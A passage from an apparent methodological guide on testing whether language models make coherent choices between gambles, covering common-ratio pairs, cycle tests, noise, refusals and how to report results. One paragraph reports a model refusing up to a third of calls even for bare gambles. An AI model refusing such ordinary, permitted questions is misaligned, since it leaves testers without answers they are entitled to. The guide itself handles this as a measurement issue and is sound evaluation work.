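| Dominance | 60 at 0.40 or 60 at 0.35 | Taking the worse chance | 50% |
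| Choice against pricing | A safer and a riskier bet | Choosing one but giving the other a higher certainty equivalent | 50% |
| Reordered or reworded copy | The same two lotteries with the order swapped | Taking a different lottery | 50% |

The dominance test, which assumes that more money is better, also works well as an attention check, because a model that often fails it may not be processing the questions correctly.

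Common-ratio pairs miss some violations of independence. A chooser with linear utility that follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² never switches on them. To catch it, the tester can replace a shared part of both lotteries instead of scaling down the probabilities:

- 50 for sure, or a 40% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 50 and a 10% chance of nothing
- a 50% chance of 50, or a 40% chance of 100

The second choice removes a 50% chance of 50 from both options in the first. This chooser values the first gamble at 48.5, so it takes the sure 50. In the second choice, it values the 50% chance of 50 at 12.5 and the 40% chance of 100 at 16, so it takes the 40% chance of 100, a switch that no expected-utility maximiser would make.

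Cycle tests become much stricter with more lotteries. A random chooser's ten answers about five lotteries fit a single ranking 12% of the time, but with seven lotteries its answers fit one only 0.24% of the time.

### Score the answers twice

The six questions below form three common-ratio pairs. The larger prize always has the higher expected value.

| First choice | Expected values | Second choice | Expected values |
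| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 for sure or 45 at 0.80 | 30 or 36 | 30 at 0.25 or 45 at 0.20 | 7.5 or 9 |
| 50 for sure or 100 at 0.60 | 50 or 60 | 50 at 0.10 or 100 at 0.06 | 5 or 6 |
| 200 for sure or 300 at 0.75 | 200 or 225 | 200 at 0.20 or 300 at 0.15 | 40 or 45 |

The tester gives one point for each choice that matches expected value and, separately, one point for each pair without a switch:

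| Chooser | EV agreement | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear utility | 6/6 | 3/3 |
| Utility √x | 0/6 | 3/3 |
| Takes the safer option only when it is certain | 3/6 | 0/3 |
| Buchak's rule, with u(x) = x and r(p) = (p + p²)/2 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Random answers (average) | 3/6 | 1.5/3 |

The EV-agreement score is higher for the chooser that contradicts itself on every pair than for the √x chooser, which never contradicts itself. It also can't distinguish the first chooser from random answers, whereas the independence score can.

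Three pairs are too few for a real test, since a random chooser gets 3/3 one time in eight. With ten pairs, it gets a perfect score one time in 1,024. A model could still pass by following a simple habit. If the tester always prints the larger prize second, a model that always picks the second option gets 6/6 and 3/3, so every question should appear in both orders. A model that always takes the better chance of winning gets the same scores as the √x chooser. A choice between a sure 10 and a 90% chance of 100 separates them, because only the √x chooser takes the gamble.

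### Look for contradictions near the point of indifference

The chooser that follows Buchak's rule shows how a test can miss a violation. It values an 80% chance of 45 at 32.4, so it turns down the sure 30, and it also chooses the gamble on 45 in the scaled-down choice. If the larger prize were 40, it would take the sure 30 in the first choice but the gamble on 40 in the scaled-down one. The violation appears only when the larger prize is between about 39.1 and 41.7.

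The results of experiments with people also depend on the choice of gambles. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reanalysed 143 studies. In 41% of them, most people took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, and in 7% the switch went the other way. In newer data covering a wider range of gambles, each kind of switch appeared in only 10% of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower rate partly to gambles that don't create enough tension between the two options.

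A tester can use a ladder of prizes to find the one at which the model is close to indifferent in the first choice, then build common-ratio pairs from prizes slightly above and below it. The final test should use new calls to the model, since reusing the answers that guided the selection would bias the result. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new problems based on the first model's earlier answers, which could automate this search.

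### Predict choices that the fit didn't use

If the model passes these tests, the tester can estimate a utility function from its choices in half of the gambles and use it to predict its choices in the other half. All versions of a gamble must go in the same half, or the tester may be predicting an answer from a reworded version of the same question.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, did this with six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They generated random pairs of gambles, fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices, and used them to predict its choices on new pairs. The best function correctly predicted 94% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. They advise checking this accuracy before interpreting the fitted curve, and say many earlier studies didn't check it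 closely.

A fitted utility function has to predict the model's answers more accurately than always guessing its more common choice. Inconsistent answers also limit how accurate the function can be. If a model gives its most common answer only 75% of the time when the tester repeats a question, even a perfect description of its preferences would predict only about 75% of its answers. A score of 60% could therefore mean that no utility function fits, or that the model's answers are noisy.

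Someone testing the VNM axioms should also restrict the candidate functions to those of ordinary expected utility theory. Wang and colleagues included others, such as those of prospect theory, because they wanted the best description of each model.

A demanding way to split the items is to fit the function on choices that include a sure amount and use it to predict the scaled-down ones. The chooser that wants certainty takes every sure amount in the table above, so it looks extremely cautious, and the function fitted to it wrongly predicts the safer option in all three scaled-down choices. The function fitted to the √x chooser predicts all three correctly.

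Mikaelson and colleagues chose not to fit a utility function because they think existing research doesn't support a single stable one for language models. Instead, they compared certainty equivalents by their position between a gamble's worst and best outcomes. This is a good way to describe caution, but it doesn't show whether one utility function explains all of a model's answers.

### Separate noise from contradictions

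A coherent chooser that sometimes slips can look incoherent. Suppose the √x chooser takes the safer option with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much higher the safer option's expected utility is. Between a sure 50 and a 60% chance of 100, d is 7.07 − 6 = 1.07, so it takes the sure 50 about 74% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by ten also divides d by ten, so it now takes the safer option only 53% of the time. If the tester asks each question once, the two answers conflict 49% of the time, almost as often as a random chooser's.

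Comparing the two percentages doesn't solve the problem, because the drop from 74% to 53% looks like the usual human switch even though this chooser's underlying preferences satisfy independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend checking instead whether the *majority* answer changes, which it doesn't here because both figures are above 50%. They show that this check isn't biased against expected utility under several common models of noise, whereas comparing the percentages can be.

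Identifying a model's majority answer requires enough calls to rule out an even split. With 50 calls, the model must give the same answer at least 33 times to do so at the usual 5% level. Showing that the 53% above isn't an even split would take about 1,350 calls. Dividing the probabilities by two instead of ten, or recording the pair as undecided, would take fewer calls.

The calls also have to vary, because fifty calls at temperature 0 may give little more information than one. Some testers avoid repeated calls by reading the probabilities a model assigns to the first word of its answer, but this measures its choice before it has written any reasoning.

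Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used that method to test five models for cycles. The models compared violations of seven moral principles in pairs and said which was worse. The options weren't lotteries, but the same approach works for gambles. The researchers ran 12 sets of comparisons for each model and checked each set against three standards:

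| Standard | Sets that met it |
| --- | --- |
| The majority answers form a single ranking | 36 of 60 |
| At least 90% of the answers to each question follow a single ranking | 8 of 60 |
| The answers could come from drawing a ranking at random each time | 13 of 60 |

The first result is much better than it looks, because majorities chosen at random would form a single ranking of seven principles only 0.24% of the time.

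The third standard allows a model to vary between several coherent rankings. No single ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so the probabilities of these three answers can add up to at most 2 in any mixture of rankings. If each answer has a probability of 60%, the majority answers form a cycle, but a mixture could still produce them because the total is only 1.8. At 70% each, the total is 2.1, which no mixture could produce. A majority cycle therefore shows that no single ranking matches the model's majority answers, but it doesn't by itself rule out switching between several rankings.

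Some of the apparent coherence may come from the order of the options. If a tester presents every pair in the order of a fixed list, a model that always picks the first option produces a perfectly consistent ranking, which reverses when the tester reverses the pairs. One of Grok's rankings reversed almost completely in this way. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the preference cycles.

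Averaging can hide contradictions in a model's answers, so testers should look for them before averaging. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, the majority answers of four of the five models formed a single ranking. Gemini's averages could also have come from a mixture of rankings, although its answers in each individual set could not.

Noise also affects comparisons between choices and prices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chooser with stable preferences may choose the safer bet more or less often than it prices that bet higher. If the noise has no systematic direction, the two percentages only have to be on the same side of 50%. A chooser with one noisy preference could then choose the safer bet 80% of the time and price it higher 60% of the time, but not 35% of the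 time.

Even this rule can fail when testers average results across models. Suppose one model always chooses the safer bet and prices it higher 55% of the time, while another chooses it 45% of the time and never prices it higher. Each model is consistent, but on average they choose the safer bet 72.5% of the time and price it higher only 27.5% of the time. Testers should therefore collect choices and prices from the same model, with the same role and settings. In experiments with people, O'Donoghue and colleagues rarely found clear evidence of unstable preferences when they used only group averages. When they linked each person's choices and prices, and made stronger assumptions about the noise, they found it in about 80% of the groupings they analysed.

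Asking a model for certainty equivalents and having it choose between gambles can give different pictures of the same model's attitude to risk. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct for certainty equivalents and also had it make 3,000 choices between gambles from the same range. The choices revealed a much more detailed pattern of preferences than the certainty equivalents did.

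A random chooser is easy to beat on all of these tests. A better comparison is a simulated expected-utility maximiser that repeats its answers as reliably as the model does. If the model's choices contradict each other much more often than the simulation's do, the noise built into the simulation can't explain the difference.

### Decide in advance which changes may matter

Coherent preferences can depend on what is at stake but not on how the tester describes it. Before running the test, the tester should write down which changes could reasonably alter the answer:

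| Change | Could a coherent chooser answer differently? |
| --- | --- |
| Order, labels or wording | No, unless it is indifferent |
| Choosing or naming a certainty equivalent | No, apart from noise |
| Larger stakes | Yes, but one utility function must fit all the stakes |
| A different good | Yes, but trades between goods must not form a cycle |
| A different beneficiary | Yes |
| An added goal or target | Yes, because the task has changed |

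Without a list of which changes in context should affect the answers, a tester can explain away any change in the answers as sensitivity to context or count it as incoherence. Andrews counts conflicts between paraphrases as violations of the axioms.

A test that uses realistic scenarios needs a baseline, because a question about crops may involve larger amounts and a wider spread of outcomes than a question about tokens. A difference in caution might then come from the numbers rather than the crops. Mikaelson and colleagues first measured each model's caution on gambles with no context, at four expected values and four spreads. They used these results to predict the model's answer to each scenario from the numbers alone, then checked how far the actual answer differed from the prediction. The context made a clear difference in ten conditions for GPT-4o but in only one, the pension fund, for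 GPT-5.6.

Testing many changes also produces false positives. If none of 42 changes had any effect, about two would still appear significant at the 5% level. Mikaelson and colleagues used a standard correction for this within each model's results.

### When the answers don't measure preferences

A model may have seen the test questions before. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gives models the same questions that psychologists put to people, so the results are easy to compare with human ones. Zhu and colleagues used a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, the amounts in Kahneman and Tversky's famous example. A model might repeat the most common human answer or what textbooks say about it, and either could differ from its answer to an unfamiliar question. The tester should add versions with new numbers, such as a choice between $2,930 for sure and a 78% chance of $4,060.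 If a model contradicts itself on only the famous version or only the new one, memory is a likely explanation.

Forced choices hide indifference, so the tester can allow "equally good" as an answer and should count a contradiction only when both majorities are clearly above 50%.

Refusals are harder to handle. Claude Opus 5.5 refused up to a third of the calls even for some bare gambles, whereas Claude Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750. Suppose a model takes the sure option in 45 of 100 calls, takes the gamble in 15 and refuses 40. Dropping the refusals gives a 75% preference for the sure option. But the true figure could be anywhere from 45%, if the model would have taken the gamble in all 40 refused calls, to 85%, if it would have taken the sure option in all of them. The tester should report this whole range, because at the low end the model takes the gamble more often than the sure option.

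The same problem arises when a tester reads answer probabilities directly. If a model gives "A" a probability of 4%, "B" 1% and other responses 95%, rescaling the first two to sum to 100% makes the model look 80% sure of A. Buchanan and Foster's completeness index measures how much probability a model puts on the offered answers. A model with a high index answers in the requested form, but it may still have no real preference between the two lotteries.

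### Report each result in its own words

Evaluators should report success at a stated goal, coherence and risk attitude separately, without combining them into an overall rationality score. They should also report how low a contradiction rate the coherence test could have detected. If 30 independent pairs produce no contradictions, the true contradiction rate on similar pairs could still be almost 10%.

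Whether a choice violates independence depends on what counts as an outcome, as in Broome's reply to Allais. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the usual common-ratio switch need not violate independence if an outcome includes what people would have received from the option they turned down. A report should therefore specify "independence over money payoffs".

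| Result | The tester can write | The tester can't conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model took the higher-EV option on 94% of items after an instruction to do so | "It followed an instruction to maximise expected payoff on 94% of items." | It is risk-neutral when nobody gives it a goal. |
| The model took the higher-EV option on 94% of items without a stated goal | "Its choices agreed with expected value on 94% of items." | Its preferences are coherent. |
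| The model valued an even chance of $100 at $25 in every wording | "It was risk-averse about this gamble." | It made a mistake. |
| The model's majority answer switched on 12 of 20 common-ratio pairs, far more often than in the simulation | "It violated independence over money payoffs, so no utility function over money fits its usual choices." | It is irrational, without a further argument that independence is a requirement of rationality. |
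| The model chose dominated options on 15% of items | "It made errors on 15% of items, assuming that more money is better." | It is risk-averse or risk-seeking. |
| The model contradicted itself no more often than the simulation | "We found no evidence against expected utility on these gambles." | It is VNM-rational in general. |
| A fitted utility function predicted 90% of new choices, close to the ceiling set by noise | "This function describes its choices among gambles like these." | It calculates utilities, or would choose the same way with other goods. |
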